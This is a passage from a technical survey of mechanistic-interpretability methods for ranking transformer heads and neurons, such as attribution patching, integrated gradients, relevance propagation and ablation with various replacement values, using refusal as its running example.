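$$A_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x |a_j(x)|$$

For a head, the length of its output vector replaces $|a_j|$. A neuron with an activation of 5 on every prompt outranks one that rises from 0 to 2 only on harmful prompts, although the second is the better candidate for a role in refusal. Subtracting the average activation on matched harmless prompts fixes this, but the score still doesn't measure what later layers do with the activation. The ranking that ruined Llama-3.1-8B in the pruning test by Eswar and colleagues was of this type.

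Attention weights measure how much a head draws on each token, and they can also be mistaken for measures of importance. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tested this reading on recurrent text classifiers, an older kind of network. It compared the effect of zeroing the largest attention weight with that of zeroing a random one. In many cases, neither change altered the classifier's decision. Attention weights rank tokens rather than heads, but a component's score can likewise be large when its effect is small.

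### What a component writes to the output

The final vector in the residual stream is a sum, so each component's own term can be scored. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) gives the usual formula for a head that writes the vector $v_i(x)$ at the last position of the prompt:

$$s_i(x) = v_i(x) \cdot d, \qquad d = u_{+} - u_{-}$$

The model uses the vectors $u_+$ and $u_-$ to compute the logits of two tokens. For refusal, these could be a token that opens a refusal and one that opens a compliant answer, and $s_i$ would then be the head's direct contribution to the difference between their logits. The paper ranks heads by how much $s_i$ changes between two kinds of prompt, which cancels the part of $s_i$ that is the same for every prompt.

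This improves on activation size because it includes the direction of the output. But it covers only the direct effect, so it misses what a head does through later heads. It also misses every component at an earlier token, since the output of such a component can reach the last position only through a later attention head. In a factual-recall prompt that Kramár and colleagues examined in Pythia-12B, at least half of the neurons, counted separately at each position, had no direct effect.

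Direct contributions can also be positive or negative, which greatly affects how many components count as important. Suppose one component adds 2 to a logit, fifty others add 0.1 each, and another fifty subtract 0.1 each. The absolute contributions total 12, and it takes 89 components to reach 90% of that. The net contribution is 2, which the first component accounts for alone.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found much the same thing in trained models. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token were a median of seven times as large as the net contribution. A single prediction seemed to rest on between 3,000 and 200,000 components (neurons and individual channels of heads) when measured against the absolute total, but it took dozens when measured against the net. In a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, 53 components accounted for 90% of the net.

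Counting how many components it takes to reach the net total can make the number needed look too small, because the largest positive terms can reach that total while the negative ones are left out. Oskin therefore checked the count by intervention. Keeping only eight components at the final position, and zeroing every other neuron and attention channel there, still gave the same token, while eight random components did not do so on any of 115 predictions. The model still computed normally at earlier positions, so the eight components produce the answer at the final position, but the answer also depends on that earlier computation.

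A component can move from one end of a ranking to the other depending on whether the ranking uses signed or absolute contributions. A head that writes strongly against refusal ranks near the top by absolute value and at the bottom by signed value. A researcher might use absolute values to find everything that influences refusal, or signed values to find only what supports it.

### Gradients as an estimate of patching

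Let $f(a)$ be the behavior metric as a function of one component's activation $a$, with later components free to respond. Patching replaces $a$ with $a'$, the activation from a contrasting prompt, and changes the metric by $f(a') - f(a)$. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$f(a') = f(a) + (a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial a} + \text{higher-order terms}$$

Dropping the higher-order terms leaves an estimate of the patching effect:

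$$\hat{I} = (a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial a}$$

This is attribution patching, which Nanda proposed in *Attribution Patching* as a fast way to find candidates for real patching. A single backward pass computes the gradient for every component, so the whole ranking takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than real patching for scoring every head in GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt. Because the gradient runs back through all the later layers, the score includes indirect effects, which the direct contribution leaves out.

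The estimate works best when the patch is small compared with the rest of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, Nanda found that it worked well for the outputs of single heads but poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compares attribution patching with full patching of single heads in Llama-3.1-70B. The Pearson correlation, which depends mostly on the few heads with large effects, was 0.983, and the top 20 heads under the two methods overlapped by 95%. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60, because most heads have almost no effect on a given task and tiny errors are enough to change their order. This disagreement matters when pruning the lowest-ranked heads, but probably not when using only the top 20.

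The three-head example from the discussion of redundancy makes it easy to check what the estimate captures. Heads A and B can each supply the whole signal and C adds a little, so

$$f(a,b,c) = \min(a+b,\,1) + 0.3c$$

with all three activations at 1. At that point $a + b$ is 2, well past the cap, so a small change in $a$ or $b$ does nothing. The local gradient is 0, 0 and 0.3. Multiplying by the distance to zero gives losses of 0, 0 and 0.3, which are also exactly what ablation gives. The estimate is perfect and the two redundant heads still score nothing. Starting with all three heads off gives a gradient of 1, 1 and 0.3, which matches restoring one head at a time. A gradient at one end of the path therefore has the same blind spot as the intervention it approximates.

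If $b$ is lowered to 0.4, the sum is 1.4, still above the cap, so the gradient for A remains 0. But ablating A reduces the output by 0.6, to 0.4. The gradient estimate is wrong because the function is flat where the gradient is taken but slopes once the sum falls below the cap.

### The repairs in AtP\*

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues studied failures of this kind in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters and built a corrected version called AtP\*. They were mainly worried about important components with low scores. A wrongly high score does little harm if the researcher then patches the top-ranked components and measures their effects directly, but this check misses important components ranked near the bottom.

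One reason gradient scores can miss a component's effect is that attention saturates. A head computes its attention weights with a softmax, which is nearly flat once one token has almost all the weight. Changing the head's query or key (the vectors that determine where it attends) may then have a large effect even though the local gradient is close to zero. The fix is to recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all heads together, this adds less compute than two forward passes.

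The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of −0.95, because a later component counteracts most of the direct effect. The true total is 0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value. Counterweights like those Ahmad and colleagues describe would produce this pattern.

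To break up the cancellation, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, blocking the gradient through one layer at a time. It then combines the absolute values of the estimates $\hat{I}_\ell$:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} |\hat{I}_\ell|$$

Among the neurons that this repaired, the three worst misses had direct effects of 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times their total effects. The first two fit the explanation, but the third had no direct effect to cancel. Averaging over many prompts made the repair less useful, because the cancellation tended to differ from one prompt to the next.

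Both repairs bring the score closer to real patching, so neither does anything for heads A and B, whose patching effect really is zero.

Scores can be averaged over examples with their signs or as absolute values. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) set three heads to eleven values between 0.01 and 0.99 and computed the gradient at each. On individual examples the gradient changed sign across these values, while the gradient accumulated over examples changed steadily in one direction. This result favors adding up signed gradients. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging, so that a head that helps on some prompts and hurts on others doesn't drop out of the ranking. However, this also makes pure noise positive, which could raise irrelevant heads in the ranking.

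### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients deals with flat regions by measuring the slope all the way from a baseline to the actual input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined the score of input $i$ as

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $x$ is the input and $x'$ the baseline. To score components, a researcher puts activations in the place of the inputs.

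Suppose all three activations in the three-head function rise together from a baseline of zero to 1. At step $\alpha$, the sum $a+b$ is $2\alpha$. The slope for A is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so its average is 0.5. B's average is also 0.5, and C's slope is 0.3 throughout.

| Score at $a=b=c=1$ | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradient, or ablation | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
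| Gradient at zero, or restoring one head | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The match with the Shapley value depends on these particular numbers. With $b$ at 0.4, integrated gradients gives A and B about 0.71 and 0.29, while their Shapley values are 0.8 and 0.2. The Shapley value uses only states in which each head is fully on or fully off, while integrated gradients uses only states in which all heads are the same fraction of the way from off to on. A network may never have been in either kind of state during training.

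Integrated gradients scores always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. They also have two other properties that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan asked for. Sensitivity means that if the input and the baseline differ in one entry and the outputs differ, that entry gets a nonzero score. The local gradient violates sensitivity at $b = 0.4$, where switching A on raises the output by 0.6 but A's gradient is 0. Implementation invariance means that two networks computing the same function get the same scores.

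Integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies these properties and a few further conditions, such as linearity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so the choice of method still rests on assumptions. The scores also depend on the choice of baseline, such as zero or the activations on a harmless prompt. Only the second baseline makes the scores measure the difference between the two prompts.

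Completeness is also less useful for components than for inputs. It holds for the heads of a single layer if the researcher treats the rest of the network as a function of their outputs. But when the list covers several layers, the scores double-count signals that pass from one head to another, as ablation scores do. Nanda notes that attribution patching scores don't add up across layers either.

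### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only one backward pass, while integrated gradients needs one for each step along the path. LRP starts with the metric at the output and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share, called its relevance, among the units that fed it. The rules for dividing relevance aim to conserve the total. A component's relevance is its activation multiplied by a coefficient, $R_i = a_i\rho_i$, and the rules determine $\rho_i$.

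In a transformer, the main rules treat certain quantities as constants during the backward pass:

- Attention weights stay fixed, so a head becomes a linear function of the vectors it copies.
- The divisor in each normalization step stays fixed.
- The ratio of output to input replaces the slope of an activation function.
- A product of two terms passes back half of its gradient, because an ordinary gradient credits the full product to both terms.

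In the three-head function, the cap turns an input of 2 into an output of 1, so the ratio is 0.5. A and B each get 0.5 without averaging along a path. If two heads contribute only as a product, the ordinary gradient gives each 1, while the halving rule gives each 0.5. The scores of 0.5 again match the Shapley values in both cases, but this agreement isn't guaranteed in a deep network.

Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, put these coefficients into attribution patching:

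$$\hat{I}_{\text{RelP}} = (a'-a)\cdot\rho$$

Li and Subramani describe RelP as taking a gradient through a replacement model that has the same forward pass as the original but a different backward pass. Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the name-completion task, in eight models. RelP matched patching more closely than the ordinary gradient did, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the Pearson correlation with patching was 0.006 for the ordinary gradient and 0.956 for RelP.

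That result is a little surprising, since RelP gives A and B 0.5 each, while patching gives them zero. RelP's coefficients aren't slopes of the model, so it isn't guaranteed to be close to patching even for small changes. Presumably, in deep networks, the noise in ordinary gradients reduces accuracy more than RelP's altered rules do. Where redundancy is strong, RelP may agree with patching less well than it did on this task. Li and Subramani found only weak agreement between RelP and a method that uses integrated gradients, so the better gradient methods don't necessarily agree with each other either.

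LRP also lacks implementation invariance, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes. This is a serious objection when the aim is to explain a prediction by its inputs, but it seems weaker for ranking components, because heads and neurons are part of the implementation.

### Gradient norms and redundant heads

Some rankings use the gradient with respect to a component's weights instead of its activations. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, tested such a score on small transformers with four layers, each with four heads and one MLP, which makes 20 components. The models learned either to reverse or to sort sequences of three to seven integers, and Ye tested them on sequences of eight to eleven. There were ten training runs for sorting and nine usable ones for reversal, each from a different random seed. The score is

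$$G_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{1}{\sqrt{N_i}}\,\big\|\nabla_{W_i}\mathcal{L}_b\big\|_F$$

where $\mathcal{L}_b$ is the loss on batch $b$, $B$ is 50, $N_i$ is the number of weights in component $i$, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squares.

Ye's gradient score measures how strongly the loss would respond to small changes in a component's weights. Ye presents the results as a failure of gradient attribution in general, but this score is not attribution patching. It contains no activation difference, has no sign, and doesn't estimate the effect of removing anything. The test is still worth having because pruning methods use scores of this type.

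On reversal, the average rank correlation between the gradient norm and mean ablation was 0.72. On sorting it was 0.27, with individual runs ranging from −0.18 to 0.64. Replacing outputs with zero instead of their average gave correlations of 0.73 and 0.34, so the replacement value doesn't explain the gap. On sorting, the gradient norm ranked many heads in the second layer far above their ablation rank, and many in the last layer far below it. Average gradient norms fell from 0.172 in the second layer to 0.052 in the last, so a head's layer accounted for part of its score.

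Ye calls the overrated components gradient bloats and the underrated ones hidden heroes. On the reversal task, ablating the two most extreme heroes reduced accuracy more than ablating the two most extreme bloats, as the names suggest (36.4 percentage points compared with 10.1). On the sorting task, ablating the bloats reduced accuracy more, by 25.4 points compared with 13.9 for the heroes.

Redundancy explains the reversal. On sorting, ablating a single bloat lowered performance by 3.1 points on average, while ablating all of a run's bloats together lowered it by 43.8. Ye reports this as 14 times more damage than the individual results predict, but that figure compares a whole group with the average for one member. Each run had about 3.5 overrated heads. If the groups consisted of those heads, adding their individual effects would predict a drop of roughly 11 points. The actual drop was about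 four times that, which is still a large difference.

The gradient norm ranked the redundant heads near the top, and as a group they mattered a great deal. Ablating heads one at a time ranked them near the bottom. The low correlation on sorting is therefore partly a failure of single-head ablation, although Ye counts it against the gradient. Whether trained language models show the same pattern is an open question that Ye leaves to future work.

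### Layers that matter and layers that change

Importance can also mean the amount that fine-tuning changes a component. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, compared this with ablation for whole layers. They define the necessity of a layer as the rise in loss when the model skips it. The plasticity of a layer is the size of the update it receives in fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the weights:

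$$N_\ell = \mathcal{L}(\text{model without } \ell) - \mathcal{L}(\text{model}), \qquad P_\ell = \|\Delta W_\ell\|_F$$

In all eight transformers with up to 14 billion parameters, the two rankings were negatively correlated, with an average rank correlation of −0.39 over ten tasks. Early layers were the most necessary, while late layers changed most. The correlation ranged from −0.74 in Llama-3.2-1B to almost zero (−0.06) in Qwen3-14B. In the models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, it was 0.07 and 0.01. Mamba models, which replace attention with a recurrent mechanism, had positive correlations of 0.22 to 0.28.

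The first layer accounted for an average of 62% of the total damage from ablation, so it alone could have produced the negative correlation between necessity and plasticity. But leaving it out changed the average correlation for the eight smaller transformers only from −0.39 to −0.35. Fine-tuning all the weights instead of using LoRA did not change the correlation's sign in any model Abbes and colleagues retrained. When they measured only attention or only MLPs, the correlations stayed negative in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen3-8B they were −0.07 for attention and 0.15 for MLPs. So the evidence for a negative correlation is for whole layers, and it may not hold for attention or MLPs separately.

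Scores that take less compute each tracked one of the two rankings, necessity or plasticity. In transformers, the norm of the weight gradient correlated at 0.47 with necessity and −0.66 with plasticity. Activation size correlated at −0.35 with necessity and 0.84 with plasticity, so pruning the layers with the smallest activations would tend to remove the ones the model most needs. One likely reason is that the residual stream grows with depth in many transformers, so late layers write larger vectors regardless of their role.

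Comparing a model's weights before and after safety training to find safety components measures plasticity, or where training changed the weights. It doesn't show which layers refusal depends on, and in a model of moderate size those layers could be at the opposite end of the network from the ones training changed.

Abbes and colleagues also argue that disagreement between scores is unavoidable, and they cite Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) as proving that no method satisfies sensitivity, implementation invariance and completeness together. That paper actually shows that integrated gradients satisfies all three. The mistake doesn't affect the measurements. Necessity and plasticity rank layers differently because they are different quantities, and even a method that satisfied every desirable axiom would still have to estimate one or the other.

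### A direct comparison

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested several of these scores side by side and proposed a new one in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. Their method starts with the vector for the correct token's logit, as the direct contribution does. It then propagates that vector backward through the network, using linear approximations and fixed activations, to get an adjusted direction for each layer. A component's score is its output multiplied by the direction for its layer. This is in effect a direct contribution that also accounts for the effects of later layers, and it needs no contrasting prompt.

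One study ranked the heads and neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a factual-recall task. It zeroed components from the top of each ranking downward, then separately restored components in the same order, and recorded the correct token's probability along the way. A good ranking gives a low average probability during removal and a high one during restoration.

| Score | Removal | Restoration |
|---|---|---|
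| Random order | 19.8 | 27.6 |
| Activation size, neurons | 0.4 | 27.6 |
| Activation size, heads | 0.7 | 93.4 |
| Gradient alone | 0.3 | 27.6 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 81.4 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 0.0 | 123.5 |

Removing components barely distinguishes the methods, because zeroing almost any set of active components destroys the answer. A low score after removal is therefore weak evidence for a ranking. Restoring components distinguishes the methods well. The gradient alone did no better than chance, and multiplying it by the activation difference raised the score from 27.6 to 81.4. Target propagation scored above 100 because restoring only the helpful components leaves out those that oppose the answer, which can make the correct token more probable than in the intact model.

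The strong result for head activations is surprising, given how much evidence there is against activation size. On a second task, name completion, head activations scored highest, with 93.1 against 86.9 for target propagation and 84.4 for attribution patching. This may be partly because the model has 1,024 heads and several hundred thousand neurons. A list that begins with heads restores far more of the network per item than one that mixes in neurons, so the scores aren't quite comparable.

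Jantsch and colleagues also checked their scores against real patching for all 1,024 heads on the second task. The top 20 heads from each method overlapped by 70%. The rank correlation was 0.905 among heads with a real effect, but only 0.39 over all heads, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. The method scores a single logit, so it misses heads that work by suppressing competing tokens, and its linear approximations may be poor for components that matter only in combination. Its main advantage is speed. It took 129 seconds on long reading-comprehension prompts, compared with 5,371 for patching.

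## What does ablation measure, and how much depends on the replacement value?

Gradient scores estimate what would happen if a component's output changed. Ablation makes the change and records the result. The researcher runs the model on a prompt $x$, overwrites the output $a_j$ of component $j$ with a replacement value $r$, lets the later layers respond, and compares the behavior metric $m$ with its value in the intact model:

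$$\Delta_j = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,m(x) - m(x;\; a_j \leftarrow r)\,\big]$$

If $m$ is the logit gap, a positive score means the component was supporting refusal. The formula does not specify $r$, and a transformer has no built-in value that represents an absent component.

An ablation can also give wrong scores because it overwrites values at the wrong point in the computation. An attention block joins its heads' outputs end to end, then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. Ablating one head requires overwriting its part before the mixing. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that overwrote values after the mixing, which removes a slice of every head's contribution. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, the scores from the correct and incorrect methods had a Pearson correlation of 0.057, and their top five heads had none in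 common.

### Six replacement values

| Replacement | Value written instead of $a_j(x)$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | What if the component wrote nothing? |
| Mean | average of $a_j$ over a set of prompts | What if it wrote the same typical output every time? |
| Resampled | $a_j(x')$ for a random prompt $x'$ | What if it responded to some other prompt? |
| Counterfactual | $a_j(x^*)$ for a prompt $x^*$ matched to $x$ | What if it missed the one detail that differs? |
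| Noise | $a_j(x)$ plus random noise | What if its information were blurred? |
| Optimal | the constant that minimizes the loss | How well could the model do without its information? |

Replacing an activation with zero requires no other prompts, and it suits pruning because a deleted head writes nothing. For other purposes zero is arbitrary, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. A head may write nearly the same large vector on every prompt, and zeroing the head removes that vector even though later layers have learned to work with it present. The choice of replacement value matters less when a researcher ablates weights instead of activations. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compares zeroing weights in a small Gemma model with setting them to the average of their matrix. The two did almost the same damage because that average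 is tiny compared with the weights.

A small example shows how zero and mean ablation can reverse a ranking. Suppose the logit gap is the sum of what the heads write. Head J writes 5 on every prompt, and head K writes 2 on harmful prompts and 0 on harmless ones. On a harmful prompt, ablation lowers the gap by these amounts:

| Replacement value | Head J | Head K |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | 2 |
| Mean over equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts | 0 | 1 |
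| Mean over harmful prompts only | 0 | 0 |
| Output on a matched harmless prompt | 0 | 2 |

Zero ablation ranks J first, although J does nothing to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Mean ablation over both kinds of prompt ranks K first. But if the researcher averages over harmful prompts only, K also scores zero, because the average contains its whole refusal signal. Mean ablation removes only what varies across the chosen prompts, so averaging over the wrong set can hide the heads most relevant to refusal.

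Resampling also deletes only what varies, but it inserts values that the component produces. McGrath and colleagues stress that mean ablation inserts the average activation, whereas resampling averages the effects of many activations. Suppose a component writes 1 or −1 equally often and a later layer squares the number, so the sign is irrelevant. Resampling correctly gives the component a score of zero. Mean ablation inserts 0, which the component never writes, and this changes the square from 1 to 0.

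Taking the replacement activations from a matched prompt gives the researcher more control. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping activations between these prompts finds components that track which leader the prompt names, but not components that register only that the answer is a country, since those behave the same on both. For refusal, a harmful request and a harmless one with nearly the same wording would serve the same purpose. Such pairs take skill to write, and for broad behaviors there may be no good ones.

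Noise is the least controlled choice. Researchers have mostly added it to the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) rather than to single components. How much information survives depends on the amount of noise.

### The optimal constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can do damage: deletion, which removes the component's information about the prompt, and spoofing, which inserts false information. Spoofing can cause later layers to treat the prompt as a different one or to receive contradictory signals. Only the damage from deletion measures how much the model depended on the component.

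The measured loss can depend heavily on the replacement value. Suppose a model relies on a single component to choose between two equally common answers, and gives the right one a probability of 0.99. If ablation only removed the component's information, and the model then gave each answer a probability of 0.5, the loss would be 0.64, measured as the KL divergence from the intact model's probabilities. Resampling replaces the component's output with its output on another randomly chosen input. Half of the time, that output signals the wrong answer, and the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.99. The average loss is then 2.25, and most of it comes from this misleading signal, an effect called spoofing.

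Optimal ablation picks the constant that does the least damage over a set of prompts:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\mathcal{L}\big(M(x;\; a_j \leftarrow a),\, M(x)\big)\,\big]$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact model's output and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. Li and Janson start from the mean and search for $a^*$ by gradient descent. No replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage. If the replacement is random, its average loss is an average over constants, and none of those constants beats the best one. For a metric that is linear in the component's output, with squared error as the loss, the best constant is simply the mean. Mean ablation is therefore a reasonable choice where the later computation is nearly linear.

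They compared the methods on GPT-2 small's name-completion task, scoring all 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. For counterfactual ablation, they replaced the names in each prompt with random ones.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual scores | Optimal score as a share of this score (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resampled | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |

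For a typical component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as replacing its output with the best constant. By Li and Janson's definition, all of the excess is spoofing. The ranking from zero ablation was also the furthest from the counterfactual ranking.

Optimal ablation's low scores aren't evidence that it is better, because it gives the lowest scores by construction. Counterfactual scores aren't a ground truth to judge it against either. The two methods also agree less than the correlation suggests. The median component had nearly the same score under both, but the average score was 0.0296 under counterfactual ablation and 0.0035 under optimal ablation. A minority of components must account for that gap, probably those near the top of the counterfactual ranking.

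Li and Janson also argue from circuits, which are sets of components and connections that perform a task. Earlier researchers had worked out the name-completion circuit by hand. When everything outside the circuit was replaced with mean, resampled or counterfactual values, an automated search found smaller circuits with 84–85% lower loss, which would suggest that the hand-made circuit was poor. With optimal values, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% lower loss. If the earlier researchers did find the main components, the other replacement values made their circuit look more incomplete than it was.

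Li and Janson concede that a well-chosen constant may make the model use mechanisms it doesn't normally use for the task. Optimal ablation also depends on the prompts, as mean ablation does. If all the prompts are harmful, the best constant for head K is 2, its full refusal signal, so K scores zero.

### How often does the choice change the result?

Later work suggests that, for large sets of components, the replacement value often matters less than the 2024 comparison implies. Li and Subramani ablated whole lists of heads and MLP blocks, first replacing activations with zero and then with the mean. The accuracy losses from the two methods had a Pearson correlation of 0.97. For lists of neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on the attribution method that produced the list. These correlations compare losses from whole lists, so errors in the scores of individual components may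 partly cancel.

Vision models provide similar evidence for single components. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) ablated the 12 attention and Mamba blocks of an image classifier one at a time. Mean ablation and resampling ranked the blocks almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Resampling did more damage, as expected, because the difference between two random draws is typically about $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as the difference between one draw and the mean. However, ranking 12 large blocks is much easier than ranking hundreds of heads with tiny effects.

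In a small example from a 2026 forum post, changing the replacement value reversed the sign of an ablation's effect. The author trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of Gemma-2-2B and found a feature that responds when a word or phrase repeats. Zeroing the output of the layer's head 3 reduced the feature's activation by 57%, which seemed to show that this one head drove the feature. Replacing the output with its mean instead raised the activation by 7%. The author concluded that no single head drove the feature.

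That conclusion may go too far, because the author averaged over the same test prompts, all of which contained a repetition. If head 3 wrote the same repetition signal on every prompt, the average would preserve that signal, as it does for head K when all the prompts are harmful. Averaging over ordinary text instead would help show whether this happened or whether zero ablation merely disrupted the layer. The result is from one model and one layer, and the author warns against relying on the effect sizes.

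The choice of replacement value matters much more when a researcher keeps a few components and replaces all the others than when they replace only those few. In a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, Oskin first replaced the components that seemed responsible for a prediction. The prediction changed in 81% of cases with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with resampled values. Oskin then kept those components and replaced the rest. The prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros, but in only 5% with means and 3% with resampled values.

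Zeros did best here because they also remove the many contributions against the predicted token, which is unrelated to the quality of the circuit. Oskin also used zeros to find that eight components are enough to produce a prediction, so that result may benefit from the same effect. By contrast, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that the researchers had to keep more components to maintain performance when they used zeros. Zero ablation can therefore make a small circuit look either better or worse than it is.

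### The off-distribution objection

Ablation has the same extrapolation problem as permutation importance, since it can put later layers in states that no prompt produces. The ablated head's score then includes the effects of how those layers behave in such states. Ablating an irrelevant head can therefore do damage if it disrupts a later component that matters.

One response is to use only replacement values that the model computes on real inputs. According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Lawrence Chan and colleagues argued that zeros and means both take a model too far from activations that can occur. Resampled and counterfactual values avoid this problem for the ablated component itself.

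Replacement values that are realistic individually can still form an unrealistic combination. If head A's output comes from a recipe and every other head's comes from a request for a weapon, each value is realistic, but no prompt produces them together. Li and Janson argue that this is nearly unavoidable, because the other neurons in a layer usually almost determine the value of any one of them. Conditional permutation, the statisticians' way of keeping data plausible, would therefore draw a value very close to the original, and almost every component would score near zero. They argue that an unusual state is harmless if the later layers compute the same thing from it. Scores are distorted by spoofing, which even a perfectly realistic value can cause.

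Developers can also address this problem by randomly switching off components during training, a method called dropout, so that the model learns to treat zero as a sign that a component has no information. But this produces a different model, and it encourages redundancy among components, which makes single components harder to rank.

### Subtracting the damage that any change would do

Another way to respond is to accept that ablation disturbs the model and measure how much of the damage an equally large disturbance would do anyway. Kousar and Zia do this most directly. Mean ablation adds a vector to the residual stream equal to the block's mean output minus its actual output. For comparison, they add the same vector with its entries shuffled, so the change has the same size and enters at the same place but no longer matches what the block computed.

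In the smallest MambaVision model tested, mean ablation of one block lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points. The shuffled change lowered average accuracy by nearly the same amount, with a difference of 0.016 points. The two rankings of the blocks were also similar (a correlation of 0.83), so the ablation ranking mostly showed which places in the network were fragile. In DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one, so the test can detect a block whose content matters.

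The shuffled control has two weaknesses. First, shuffling can move large values into channels whose values are normally small, which can do more damage than the ablation itself. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the shuffled change caused a 10.1-point drop, while the real ablation caused a drop of only 1.4 points. Second, a block may still matter in combination with others even if ablating it alone does no more damage than the control. Ablating all six attention blocks of the small MambaVision model together caused a 20.6-point drop, compared with 7.8 points for shuffled changes of equal size.

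Researchers who study language models usually match the number of components instead of the size of the change. Li and Subramani subtract the damage from a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the listed set}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

For lists from the integrated-gradients method, the average was 0.56 when components were replaced with zeros and 0.59 when they were replaced with means. For lists from RelP, it was 0.11 with zeros and 0.14 with means. In this comparison, the method used to choose the components affected the average far more than the replacement value did.

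Huang compared the five highest-scoring heads for the copying task with 1,000 random sets of five, using prompts that weren't used to select the top heads. Zeroing one of the top heads lowered the log-probability of the correct word by an average of 0.412, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. The general disruption from zeroing a head can't easily explain such a gap. But the controls match only the number and layers of the heads, not the size of their outputs, so a head with a large constant output would also stand out.

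*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses a more closely matched control for features. The researchers ablated 26 features linked to a model correcting itself when it drifts off topic, and self-correction fell. Self-correction did not fall when they ablated three random sets of 26 features that were active about as often and as strongly.

A badly matched control can create an apparent effect. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) reports a test of a method for choosing the layers at which to ablate a concept. In the first version of the test, the method seemed to beat its control in 94.5% of comparisons, but it ablated an average of 2.57 layers and the control only one. When both ablated the same number of layers, the method won 53.3% of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance.

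### Removing a component or restoring it

Most of the experiments so far remove something from the intact model. Restoration is a patching experiment that tests whether a component is sufficient for the behavior. It takes the component's activation from a clean prompt, which produces the behavior, and pastes it into a run on a corrupted prompt, which doesn't. The score is how much of the behavior returns. Removal with a counterfactual value does the reverse, pasting a corrupted activation into the clean run. Researchers call removal "noising" and restoration "denoising", even when they add no noise.

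Removal tests a component while the rest of the network works normally, whereas restoration tests it while the rest is disrupted. Redundant heads therefore rank low under removal and high under restoration, and synergistic heads rank the opposite way.

*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) recommends running both experiments and combining the results. In the earlier examples, where two redundant or two synergistic heads produced a signal worth 1, taking the higher of each head's two scores would give all four heads a score of 1. Keeping the two scores separate also shows which heads are redundant.

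Restoration has its own bias, towards late components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Removing either the head or the neuron lowers that logit, but only restoring the neuron brings it back, because the neuron's saved activation already reflects what the head copied. A restoration ranking for refusal could similarly favor components that produce the refusal over those that detect the harm.

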